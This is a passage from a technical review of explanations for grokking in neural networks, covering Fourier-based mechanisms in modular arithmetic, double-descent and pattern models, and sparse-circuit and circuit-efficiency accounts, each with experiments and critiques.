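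He and colleagues call this a lottery-ticket mechanism, after an earlier hypothesis that large networks contain small subnetworks with lucky starting weights. In their summary, the frequency with the largest starting size and the smallest phase mismatch comes to dominate. Their theorem proves that when all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size κ, the one with the smallest mismatch dominates with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. This takes time of order (log p)/(pκ), up to smaller factors. The advantage of a larger starting size follows from the equations and appears in their simulations, but the theorem does not cover it.

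The proof also assumes very small initial weights, neurons that square their input, infinitely small training steps and a training set that contains every pair. In practice, squaring made training unstable because a few well-aligned neurons outgrew the rest. ReLU networks trained reliably, and each neuron approximately kept its frequency, with weak components at multiples such as three and five times that frequency.

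The theorem explains why a neuron settles on one frequency, but not why a whole transformer uses only five. If enough neurons settle on frequencies independently, together they will cover every frequency, as they did in this network. The theorem also doesn't explain the delay in generalization, because it assumes training on every pair.

### Three stages with a test set

To study the delay, He and colleagues trained a model on 75% of the pairs for addition mod 23, with a weight decay of 2. They identified one memorizing stage and two generalizing stages.

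By about step 1,000, the network had learned the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, but its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero. It then learned the rest. At the end of the stage, near step 2,200, test accuracy was around 70%, and all the correct answers were for mirror images of training pairs. Each neuron already had one leading frequency, with noise at the others. The researchers call this a perturbed Fourier solution and attribute it to the same competition, distorted by the missing data.

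In the next stage, the loss gradient and weight decay were both active. The weight norm kept growing, but weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies, and test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss was so small that weight decay dominated. The norm then declined, and test accuracy rose slowly toward 100%.

This sequence only partly matches the one Nanda and colleagues found. Both groups attribute the final cleaning to weight decay. But in the transformer, memorization did not use the key frequencies, and test loss dropped while the weights were shrinking. In the smaller network, the memorized solution already had some Fourier structure, and test loss dropped most sharply while the weights were still growing. The experiments differ in architecture, modulus and the share of data used for training, any of which could explain the mismatch. The phase boundaries therefore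 describe particular runs and may not apply to other networks.

### Testing the predictions

If the account is right, Fourier structure should grow before test accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues saw this in their repeated runs and in a two-layer transformer, where excluded loss also changed fairly smoothly before grokking. But Fourier structure also grows in some networks that never grok, so its growth is not sufficient for grokking.

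The account also predicts that regularization, usually weight decay, should control whether and when a network generalizes. In the transformer, weaker weight decay delayed grokking. In a typical run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form, although other set-ups can generalize late without weight decay. With p = 53, the usual weight decay of 1 never led to generalization, but a weight decay of 5 did. The researchers suspect that such a small table is easy to memorize, so only stronger decay favors the algorithm over memorization.

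More recent evidence comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. They trained a two-layer network on 80% of the pairs for addition mod 113, after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones. The results depended strongly on weight decay:

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
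| 0 | learned | memorized | about 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | learned | memorized | almost 100% correct |
| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | learned |
| 0.001 | training fails | training fails | training fails |

Most neurons shrank toward zero, and the few that grew each had a dominant frequency. Wang and colleagues explain this with a threshold in their equations: a neuron avoids shrinking to zero only if its fastest-growing frequency would grow sharply within a certain time. Stronger weight decay shortens that time.

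Finally, the starting weights should predict which frequencies will survive. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already tested this in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, using networks with a trainable embedding. They reused each of ten random embeddings in 50 training runs, varying the other starting weights and the data. A frequency's initial strength in the embedding had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which it survived. A frequency survived almost every time when they strengthened it well above the rest, and rarely when they weakened it far below the average.

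They also trained a simple classifier to predict which frequencies would survive from each one's initial strength and its growth in the first few steps, and it was 83.8% accurate. With p = 59, a modulus they used, there are 29 frequencies, of which three to five typically survive. Predicting that none survive would then be right 83 to 90% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the two classes were balanced, and the interventions are better evidence.

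Even so, the prediction is only statistical. Some initially strong frequencies died out, and in embeddings with just two strong frequencies, training sometimes strengthened one that had started near zero. Ding and colleagues also modeled each frequency's growth well with equations in which the frequencies help or hinder one another. The independence that He and colleagues derive for small weights may therefore not hold in networks where all neurons share an embedding.

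### Measures that need the answer in advance

Calculating restricted and excluded loss requires knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. Researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. They can therefore use a measure of this kind to find when a known circuit formed, but not to detect an unknown one as it forms.

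Nanda and colleagues partly solve this problem by computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, which gives broadly similar curves. One must still know in advance that the network will use waves, but not which frequencies. They accept that their measures apply to one task and cannot predict when the jump will come. For larger models, they hope that partial knowledge of a mechanism, automated analysis or measures that work across tasks will be enough.

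A deeper form of the objection is that knowing the final algorithm does not explain why training finds it. Wang and colleagues extend this criticism to He and colleagues, who assumed from the outset that the weights should be described as sums of waves. Their own derivation starts from the training data and obtains the waves from the addition table. For a fixed a, the correct answer is always b moved a places around the circle, so the matrix that matches each b to its answer is a shift. The order of two shifts doesn't matter, and matrices with this property have a common set of eigenvectors, patterns that each matrix changes only by a constant factor. For shifts, the eigenvectors are the Fourier waves. While the weights are small, the main part of the gradient depends on the data only through these matrices, so each wave develops separately.

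The method also works for XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Its matrices have different eigenvectors, which are patterns of +1 and −1 known as the Hadamard basis. In a network trained on XOR, the neurons that grew took on those patterns. The derivation also implies that the activation function needs a quadratic component. Networks with tanh, which has none, generalized very poorly, while networks that squared their inputs did well.

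Wang and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's frequency by simulating their simplified equations from the same starting weights as a real 50-neuron network trained on the full table for p = 7. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simulation identified it correctly for 93% of those neurons. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would be correct about 33% of the time.

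This answers much of the objection about why waves appear, at least for two-layer networks early in training. The objection about time still stands. The simplified equations hold only in a particular regime, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that they remain accurate throughout training. The theorem of He and colleagues concerns how long one frequency takes to dominate a neuron, not the gap between memorizing and generalizing. The existing derivations of that gap come from the kernel account and mostly do not use the Fourier algorithm.

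Nanda later argued that people overrate parts of the work. In a review of his write-up with Lieberum, he says its main value was to prove that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network in detail. He writes that the techniques are specific to modular addition and not very useful on real models, and that even a one-layer language model is far harder to interpret. He also thinks treating grokking as a key to how language models learn can be misleading, because grokking is fragile, requires many passes over the same data, and disappears with slightly more or less data. He still finds it plausible that individual circuits in large models each form in a sudden transition, but says this needs much more evidence from real models.

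## The double descent account: fast and slow patterns

Davies and colleagues attribute the delay to patterns that a network learns slowly. They use "pattern" to mean any way of getting answers right, from a memorized table to a general rule. The idea comes from research on double descent, and they don't specify which algorithm a network learns.

### Double descent in model size and in training time

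Textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped curve because a model that gains parameters first captures more of the real structure in the data and then begins to fit chance patterns in the training set. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, followed this curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Test error peaked near the threshold and then fell again, typically below the lowest point of the U, a pattern called model-wise double descent.

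In one example, they trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. With ten outputs for each image, there are 40,000 numbers to fit, and the threshold did lie at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden neurons. Their explanation is that a model at the threshold has very few possible solutions, while a larger model has many, and training tends to find one of small norm. When they fitted a curve to ten points using 40 random features, the norm of the coefficients was about 695. With 4,000 features it was about 159, and the curve was smoother.

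Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape over training time. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and deliberately mislabeled some of the photographs (label noise). With 20% label noise, the test error of a large network fell, rose as its training error approached zero, and then fell again. This pattern is called epoch-wise double descent, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. The test error of medium-sized networks followed the ordinary U, falling and then rising.

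To unite the two forms, they defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. Both longer training and extra parameters raise this number, so a large network would cross the interpolation threshold during training.

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, trace double descent curves in linear models to the late 1980s, before the phenomenon had its name. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues against treating it as peculiar to modern networks. Double descent may matter little in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common training practices such as early stopping suppress it.

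### Why test error can fall twice

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, rejected the idea that epoch-wise double descent comes from growing complexity. They argued that different parts of a model overfit at different times. Their simplest case is linear regression with many more examples than features. After t training steps, the test error is close to a constant plus one term for each feature:

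U(t) = vθ²(1 − ηv)²ᵗ + (s²/n)(1 − (1 − ηv)ᵗ)²

Here v is the variance of the feature, θ its true coefficient, η the learning rate, s² the variance of the noise in the labels and n the number of examples. The first part is the true relation the model has yet to learn, which shrinks with training, while the second is the noise it has fitted, which grows. Each feature therefore has its own U-shaped curve, and the curves for features with large variance reach their minimum sooner.

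Their illustration uses two features with η = 0.05. The fast feature has v = 1 and θ = 1.5, and the slow one has v = 0.0225 and θ = 10, so each contributes 2.25 to the error at the start. If s²/n is also 2.25, each feature's error falls from 2.25 to 1.125 and climbs back, reaching its minimum near step 14 for the fast feature and near step 616 for the slow one. The total error starts at 4.5, falls to 3.3 by step 14, rises to 4.1 near step 80 and falls again to 3.4 near step 600. It eventually climbs back to 4.5 as the slow feature overfits too. If the slow feature gets a learning rate 44 times larger, the two minima coincide and the total error falls only once, to 2.25.

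The same remedy worked in a five-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. The last layer learned faster than the others. When Heckel and Yilmaz lowered its learning rate, the second descent disappeared and the lowest test error fell.

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, derived the error curve for a linear model with a strong and a weak group of features. The model learned the strong group first and overfitted, and the error fell again when it learned the weak group. This second descent appeared when the strength ratio was 100. At a ratio of 100,000, the model practically never learned the weak features, and the curve showed ordinary overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues suggested that grokking is an extreme case, in which the model learns the weak, slow features long after the training loss has become very small.

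Stephenson and Lee added the condition that noise affects the fast features but not the slow ones, which makes late learning beneficial in their linear model. In ResNet-18, epoch-wise double descent appeared only when at least about 2.5% of the labels were wrong. It disappeared when they kept only the 100 strongest components of the images, though accuracy also fell because the discarded components were informative. It also disappeared, without reducing accuracy, when they replaced the final layer's weights with an estimate of where long training would take them. They count this as a counterexample to the complexity hypothesis, since the network still passed the point where it fit its training set.

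There is therefore good evidence that differences in learning speed are a cause of epoch-wise double descent, at least when labels are noisy. The mathematical analysis mostly covers linear models. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) found that two-layer linear models can show the effect under conditions where one-layer models cannot, so results for one-layer models may not carry over to deeper networks.

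### The pattern model

Davies and colleagues replaced features with patterns and gave each one a growth curve. The probability that pattern i gets a training example right at time t is

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ))).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near zero to a ceiling γᵢ, the largest share of examples the pattern can ever get right. It reaches half its ceiling at time bᵢ, and αᵢ sets how steeply it rises. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. Because the model treats the patterns as independent, training accuracy is

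acc_train(t) = 1 − (1 − p₁(t))(1 − p₂(t)) ⋯ (1 − pₙ(t)).

For test accuracy, each pattern has a further number gᵢ between 0 and 1, which measures how well it generalizes. Let A be a set of patterns, P_A(t) the probability that exactly those patterns get a training example right, and G(A) the average of their g values. Test accuracy is then the sum over all possible sets,

acc_test(t) = Σ P_A(t) · G(A),

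where the empty set contributes nothing. A pattern that often succeeds in training therefore has more influence on the test set.

The averaging has one exception. If training prefers pattern k, then G(A) = gₖ for every set A that contains k, so the preferred pattern overrides the others. This rule represents the inductive bias of training, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

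The model uses three types of pattern. Heuristics develop early and generalize well but cover only some examples. Overfitting patterns develop a little later and generalize poorly. Slow patterns generalize well, and training favors them.

### Grokking and double descent in the same model

The simplest case of grokking involves only an overfitting pattern and a preferred slow pattern, with no heuristic. Both have a ceiling of 1, but g is 0 for the overfitting pattern and 1 for the slow one. The slow pattern determines the test answer wherever it works, so the answer is right there and wrong everywhere else. Test accuracy therefore matches the slow pattern's curve exactly, while training accuracy follows the overfitting pattern and reaches 100% much earlier.

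For example, suppose the overfitting pattern has b = 10 and α = 1, and the slow pattern has b = 100 and α = 0.1. Training accuracy passes 99% at about time 15 and test accuracy passes 95% at about time 129, a delay of about 115. Without the preference rule, the two patterns would have equal influence on the decision at the end, and test accuracy would stop rising at 50%.

For double descent, take a heuristic with a ceiling of 0.6 and g = 1, an overfitting pattern with a ceiling of 1 and g = 0, and a preferred slow pattern with a ceiling of 0.8 and g = 1. If each reaches its ceiling before the next one starts, the accuracies are:

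| Patterns at their ceiling | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Heuristic and overfitting | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Heuristic, overfitting and slow | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Test accuracy drops to 0.30 because the overfitting pattern now applies to every example. Accuracy is 0.5 on the 60% of examples that the heuristic also covers, since the two patterns' accuracies of 1 and 0 are averaged, and zero on the other 40%. The slow pattern then determines the predictions for 80% of the examples and gets them all right. Accuracy on the remaining 20% stays at 0.30, so overall accuracy rises to 0.80 + 0.06 = 0.86. Without the preference rule, it would be 0.54, lower than before the overfitting began.

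Davies and colleagues can switch their model between grokking and double descent by changing only the ceilings of the heuristic and the slow pattern. The model produces grokking when the heuristic is weak and the slow pattern is complete, and double descent when the heuristic is strong and the slow pattern is incomplete. It therefore predicts a continuum of curves between the two.

### Experiments on division modulo 97

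If grokking and double descent share the same dynamics, grokking should occur as model size grows, just as double descent does. To test this, Davies and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each, with a very weak weight decay of 0.00001. They varied the embedding dimension, which is the number of coordinates used to represent each symbol.

As the dimension grew, training accuracy rose first. Test accuracy rose only at larger sizes, so some networks fitted the training set but still failed on the test set. Over the same sizes, test loss fell, rose sharply around the point where networks began to fit the training set, and fell again. Davies and colleagues call this model-wise grokking and were the first to demonstrate it. The result supports the parallel between size and training time, but a larger network may simply get further in 400,000 steps.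 The experiment does not show that the same patterns appear in the same order as size increases and as training proceeds.

Their other experiment found a heuristic in the original grokking task. The network learned early that zero divided by any number is zero, and at that point it got 96 test equations right. If half the table is held back for testing, the test set contains about 48 equations of the form 0/b, and guessing among 97 answers gets about 48 of the other 4,608 test equations right. The full table also has 96 equations of the form 0/b, but that is a coincidence.

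Test accuracy thus briefly reached about 2%, twice the chance level. Accuracy on the other equations then fell below chance as the network memorized its training set. Davies and colleagues think this is because training and test answers are anti-correlated. Each answer occurs exactly once for a given divisor, so if 10/5 = 2 is in the training set, no test equation with divisor 5 has the answer 2. A network that favours the answers it has memorized for that divisor will do worse than one that guesses at random.

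The bump also appears in the curves of Power and colleagues, who did not comment on it. It is too small to notice on an ordinary accuracy plot, but a logarithmic scale shows a small double descent in the grokking run. The pattern model explains the bump with a heuristic that solves only equations of the form 0/b. These are one in 97 of the equations, so the heuristic's accuracy cannot exceed about 1%.

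### What the model predicts and what it assumes

The account predicts grokking across model sizes, and also that changing how quickly the patterns are learned relative to each other should change the delay before generalization. Liu and colleagues had already found in a simple network that generalization came sooner when the embedding had a higher learning rate than the layers after it. Davies and colleagues count this as support because it resembles how Heckel and Yilmaz removed double descent.

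The model's main weakness is that it takes the patterns' speeds and the preference among them as inputs. In the worked example, raising the slow pattern's b from 100 to 1,000 lengthens the delay from about 115 to about 1,015, and the model provides no way to determine which value is right. Davies and colleagues call α the learning speed, but it mostly affects how steep the rise is, while b determines when it comes. Three patterns require twelve numbers and a choice of preferred pattern, which is enough to reproduce many different curves. The model therefore describes grokking curves without deriving them from training. In contrast, the proof by Xu and colleagues for linear regression bounds the delay in terms of the training settings.

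It is also unclear what counts as one pattern. Manir and Rupa's network already answered mirror-image pairs correctly during the plateau, and these were about a fifth of its test set. If the overfitting pattern has g = 0.2, the model predicts a plateau at 20%, as observed. If answering mirror images is a separate heuristic with a ceiling of 0.2 and g = 1, the averaging rule predicts a plateau at 10%.

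Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured speeds instead of assuming them. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of each table for division modulo ten primes from 97 to 139, and recorded how many epochs each network took to reach 99% test accuracy. To measure memorization separately, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of randomly labeled examples, which contain no rule to learn.

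Small networks learned division faster than they could memorize random labels, and they generalized without a delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. As networks grew, memorization sped up more than generalization did, and beyond a certain size all ten random starting points led to grokking. Ranking the primes by the size at which memorization became as fast as generalization gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which all ten runs began to grok (rank correlation 0.988), but the first size was typically 48% larger than the second.

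Song and Ye then fitted formulas to the two times and extrapolated them to predict that no size of network would grok consistently above p ≈ 168. In tests on larger primes, they found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The pattern model alone could not have predicted this threshold. Still, the measured time to generalize includes any memorizing that happens in the same run, so it does not isolate the speed of a slow pattern. The formulas also need recalibration whenever the training settings change.

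Song and Ye's results for small networks differ from those of Davies and colleagues. Davies and colleagues found that networks just large enough to fit the training set failed to generalize within 400,000 steps, whereas the smallest networks that Song and Ye could train to fit the set generalized at once. Different training settings may explain the difference, but it means that model-wise grokking does not follow a fixed sequence of stages.

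The account must also explain why training favors the slow pattern. In modular addition, where the slow pattern is the Fourier algorithm, one possible explanation is Varma and colleagues' idea that this algorithm needs a smaller weight norm. Weight decay would then favor it, and weight decay does speed up grokking. But in Pezeshki and colleagues' double descent experiments, moderate weight decay kept the network from learning slow features, because those features needed large weights. Davies and colleagues suggest that in grokking, weight decay mainly hinders memorization. That is plausible, but the pattern model has no term for weight decay, so it is compatible with either effect.

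Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, raise a related problem for double descent itself. They trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. It learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs and the wrongly labelled ones over the next several thousand, while test loss rose. Test loss fell from about epoch 7,000, even though the network kept fitting the wrong labels. Five-layer and three-layer networks fitted the wrong labels equally well but showed no second descent.

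Learning speeds explain the order of these events, but Kubo and colleagues argue that they cannot explain how a network generalizes well while it still fits the noise. The pattern model assumes a preference rule that produces this result. Kubo and colleagues found that the later layers of the seven-layer network increasingly separated the correctly labelled images of a class from the wrongly labelled ones, which could let the network store the wrong labels without disrupting the general pattern it had learned. But the five-layer network separated them to a similar degree, so separation alone does not produce the second descent.

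## The sparse-solution account: a few neurons take over

In their pattern model, Davies and colleagues do not specify what a slow pattern looks like inside a network. Merrill and colleagues found that on sparse parity it is a handful of neurons. After grokking, six or eight of the network's 1,000 neurons accounted for all of its predictions. Their work builds on that of Barak and colleagues, who showed how gradient descent can find the hidden positions.

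### How training finds the hidden positions

In experiments with fresh examples, Barak and colleagues found evidence that gradient descent doesn't find the hidden positions by luck, even though accuracy doesn't reveal a nearly correct guess. If training were a random search, some runs would succeed almost at once, but none did in a million runs. The time to success also depended mainly on a network's random starting weights, and much less on which examples it saw.

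Their explanation is that the gradient reveals the positions even while accuracy doesn't. The simplest case is a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, trained to make its output agree in sign with the answer y. Gradient descent then changes the weight on input xᵢ in proportion to the average of

y · xᵢ · s,

where s is 1 if the inputs add up to at least zero and 0 otherwise. The answer y is the product of the k hidden inputs. If xᵢ is one of them, it appears twice in y · xᵢ and cancels, because its square is 1, which leaves a product of k − 1 inputs. If xᵢ is irrelevant, y · xᵢ is a product of k + 1 inputs. For small k, the sign of the sum is more strongly related to the shorter product, so the hidden positions get a larger gradient.

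For five inputs and two hidden positions, the average is 3/16 at the hidden positions and −1/16 at the others. The first step raises the two relevant weights and lowers the rest by a third as much. With 41 inputs, the relevant weights would move 39 times as far as the others. But for k hidden positions, the difference between the averages shrinks as the number of inputs n grows, roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples.

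For odd k, the difference vanishes in this symmetric example. Barak and colleagues' theorem for ReLU networks covers only even k and very large batches of examples, but in their experiments, networks also learned parities with k = 3, and even with one example per step.

To explain the sudden drop in error, they analyzed an idealized network that multiplies k weighted sums, each containing one hidden position. If the relevant weights start equal, each grows according to dw/dt = wᵏ⁻¹. With k = 3, doubling the weight quadruples its growth rate, as with the competing frequencies inside a neuron in modular addition. The other weights don't change on average. For long strings and k of at least 3, nearly all the training time passes before the error falls even to 49%. In trained networks, the largest change in any weight from its initial value grew while the loss stayed flat.

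### From 1,000 neurons to six or eight

Merrill and colleagues studied training on limited data that the network can memorize. They trained a network with one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons five times, each time with new starting weights and 1,000 new training examples. They used 40 inputs, three hidden positions and a weight decay of 0.01. The loss, max(0, 1 − y · f(x)), is zero for any example whose output f(x) has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Once every training example meets this condition, the loss has no gradient and only weight decay changes the weights.

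To find out which neurons matter, the researchers ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and deleted them one by one, starting with the smallest. The active subnetwork is the smallest set that still makes the same predictions as the full network on a given set of inputs. This subnetwork was large while the network was memorizing, and shrank by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. At the end, it contained six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two.

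They then followed these neurons back through training and compared them with all the other neurons and with a random group of the same size. The three groups had similar average norms until shortly before the jump. The final neurons then grew rapidly while the others slowly decayed. The neurons that had dominated during memorization, when the final neurons were nearly inactive, grew slightly at first and then shrank toward zero.

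The researchers also tested each group of neurons alone on the 100 test inputs. From the jump onward, the final neurons reproduced the full network's predictions, and the predictions of the remaining neurons got worse. Merrill and colleagues interpret this as a competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one. They saw the same pattern with a tenth of the weight decay, and with four hidden positions instead of three.

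### A parity network with six neurons

The sizes six and eight may reflect how the neurons compute parity. Three inputs have eight possible combinations, so a network can use one neuron to recognize each combination. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a network that needs only six neurons, where σ is ReLU:

h₁ = σ(−x₁ − x₂ + 10x₃ − 9)

h₂ = σ(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2)

h₃ = σ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

h₄ = σ(x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃ − 9)

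h₅ = σ(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2)

h₆ = σ(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 2)

The output is 10(h₂ + h₃ + h₅ + h₆) − h₁ − h₄, and its sign is the answer. Working through all eight inputs confirms that the construction is correct:

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Parity | Neurons above zero | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | h₃ = 1 | 10 |
| +1, −1, −1 | +1 | h₄ = 3, h₆ = 1 | 7 |
| −1, +1, −1 | +1 | h₅ = 1 | 10 |
| −1, −1, +1 | +1 | h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 | 7 |
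| +1, +1, −1 | −1 | h₄ = 1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | −1 | h₁ = 1 | −1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −1 | h₁ = 1 | −1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | h₄ = 1 | −1 |

Four of the neurons each detect one of the inputs with parity +1. The other two, h₁ and h₄, respond to the inputs with parity −1. They also respond to two inputs with parity +1, but for those inputs the weight of 10 on another neuron outweighs their contribution.

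Merrill and colleagues only speculate that their trained networks work like this, because their evidence is the number of neurons, not what each one computes. A network with four neurons can also compute the parity of three inputs, but training never produced one. That isn't surprising, since weight decay penalizes the size of the weights, not the number of neurons.

### Does the growth of these neurons cause the jump?

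Merrill and colleagues think the growth of a few neurons probably causes the jump in test accuracy, but they did not test this by stopping the neurons from growing or making them grow earlier. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but something else could have caused both the growth and the jump.

Later experiments did intervene, but on all the weights at once. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, used the same parity set-up and briefly raised or lowered weight decay at different points of the plateau. Early in the plateau, these changes had no consistent effect on when the network generalized. Later, while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger decay consistently made generalization happen sooner and weaker decay delayed it. In another parity experiment, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that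 varying the learning rate fourfold changed the time to grok about fourfold, but changed the total weight norm at grokking by only about 3%. These results link the timing of grokking on sparse parity to weight decay and the total weight norm, but they don't isolate the growth of the few neurons that take over.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal representations of a transformer learning modular arithmetic while keeping its total weight norm on its usual course (*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*). This delayed grokking by about 8,300 steps on average. The total norm therefore does not determine the timing by itself, though particular neurons could still have grown more slowly than usual.

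Merrill and colleagues point out that the dense subnetwork is also not purely a memorized table. Their evidence comes from a different network on a different task, the transformer that could answer mirror-image addition pairs before it grokked. On parity, test accuracy was at chance before the jump, though the network may still have been making progress that did not show up in test accuracy, as in the experiments of Barak and colleagues.

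The detailed evidence for the takeover comes from one small task, but other papers also report neurons becoming inactive. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that the share of inactive neurons fell during memorization and rose again before grokking, and that the rise began sooner with stronger weight decay. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) describes many neurons becoming inactive during grokking on a task from the physics of magnets. Neither result shows that a few remaining active neurons produce all the predictions.

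### Circuit efficiency

In Varma and colleagues' toy model, the lookup table that needed less weight norm came to dominate. For real networks, they call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm. When two circuits both fit the training set, the more efficient one gains more from growing and loses less to weight decay, so training shifts weight toward it.

The norm needed to memorize the training set grows with the number of examples, while the norm needed for the general algorithm does not. Memorizing should therefore need less norm only when there are very few examples. At some critical dataset size the two circuits need the same norm, and grokking should occur only above that size. The strength of weight decay should not affect the critical size, because it does not change how much norm either circuit needs.

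To measure efficiency, the researchers trained transformers on addition mod 113 so that each contained essentially one kind of circuit. They produced memorizing networks by giving the training pairs random answers, and generalizing networks by using large training sets and checking that more than 95% of the logits' norm came from Fourier waves. At a given logit size, the memorizing networks needed a larger parameter norm when they had more examples, and the generalizing networks did not. Efficiency varied a lot between random initializations for both kinds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

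#### Ungrokking

If the critical dataset size exists, a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing when it continues training on fewer examples than that. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table and then on small parts of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy dropped sharply to near zero, although the networks had seen no new examples that could have overwritten the rule. The drop came at almost the same size for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted. Networks also ungrokked on nine other tasks, and on most of them the size again barely depended on weight decay.

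#### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. The theory then allows a network either to settle on one circuit or to combine both and reach only middling test accuracy after a delay. Varma and colleagues looked for the second outcome, which they call semi-grokking, in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs. At least six runs showed it, including one with 83% test accuracy.

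Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. One run with 1,532 pairs stayed near 55% for ten million epochs before it reached 100%. The researchers suspect that such a network first finds a moderately efficient generalizing circuit and later a better one. They also suspect that many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalized fully with more training.

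The two experiments also give different critical sizes. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while ungrokked networks ended at that level with 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the result, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network learns.

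Their account also depends on weight decay, and some networks grok without it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grokked addition and subtraction while their weight norm kept rising, and presents this as a counterexample to circuit efficiency. The result shows that the norm need not fall, but without weight decay the norm can rise simply because training keeps widening the margins. A test of efficiency would have to compare the norms that the two circuits need to produce the same logits. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits and that weight decay strengthens this tendency.

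### Pruning and lottery tickets

An efficient circuit does not have to be sparse. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested whether sparsity itself helps a network generalize. They trained a small network on addition mod 67 until it grokked, deleted the smallest 60% of its individual weights, reset the rest to their original starting values and trained it again. This time, test accuracy rose at almost the same time as training accuracy. The delay between the two was also shorter in transformers and on sparse parity.

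The pruned network had a smaller norm and fewer weights, so Minegishi and colleagues tested each property separately. Full networks scaled down to the same starting norm were still slower than the pruned network. Equally sparse networks pruned before training, whether by standard methods or at random, were no faster than the unpruned network. The researchers conclude that what matters is which weights remain.

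That is good evidence that having few weights is not enough. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the original delay, because the weights were chosen from a network that had already solved the task. When the weights were chosen from a network that had not yet grokked, the pruned network did not fully generalize.

In another experiment, they started from a network that had memorized its training set and let gradient descent choose which weights to delete, without changing the values of the others. Test accuracy then developed as follows:

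| Method | Epoch 600 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with weight decay | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting weights only | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Deletion alone brought the network most of the way to generalizing, so the memorizing network already contained weights that could generalize once others were deleted. Ordinary training still did better than deletion alone by epoch 1,000, which suggests that adjusting the remaining weights also matters.

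In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) added several brain-inspired controls to networks trained on sparse parity and on a noisy classification task. Making the connections sparser during training helped generalization, but regulating each neuron's activity helped more.

### Penalties that favor sparse or low-rank solutions

Another way to test the role of sparsity is to encourage it directly. Under weight decay, small weights shrink slowly and rarely reach zero. An ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, shrinks every weight by the same amount at each step and can set small ones to zero. A nuclear-norm penalty does the same to a matrix's singular values and so favors low rank.

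*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) showed that both penalties can produce grokking. In one experiment, a model had to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 weighted sums of the list. It soon found a wrong list that matched all 30 sums, and found the right one much later. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.00001, the penalty could reduce a number by only 0.000001 per step, so it would take about 100,000 steps to remove a value of 0.1 that should be zero.

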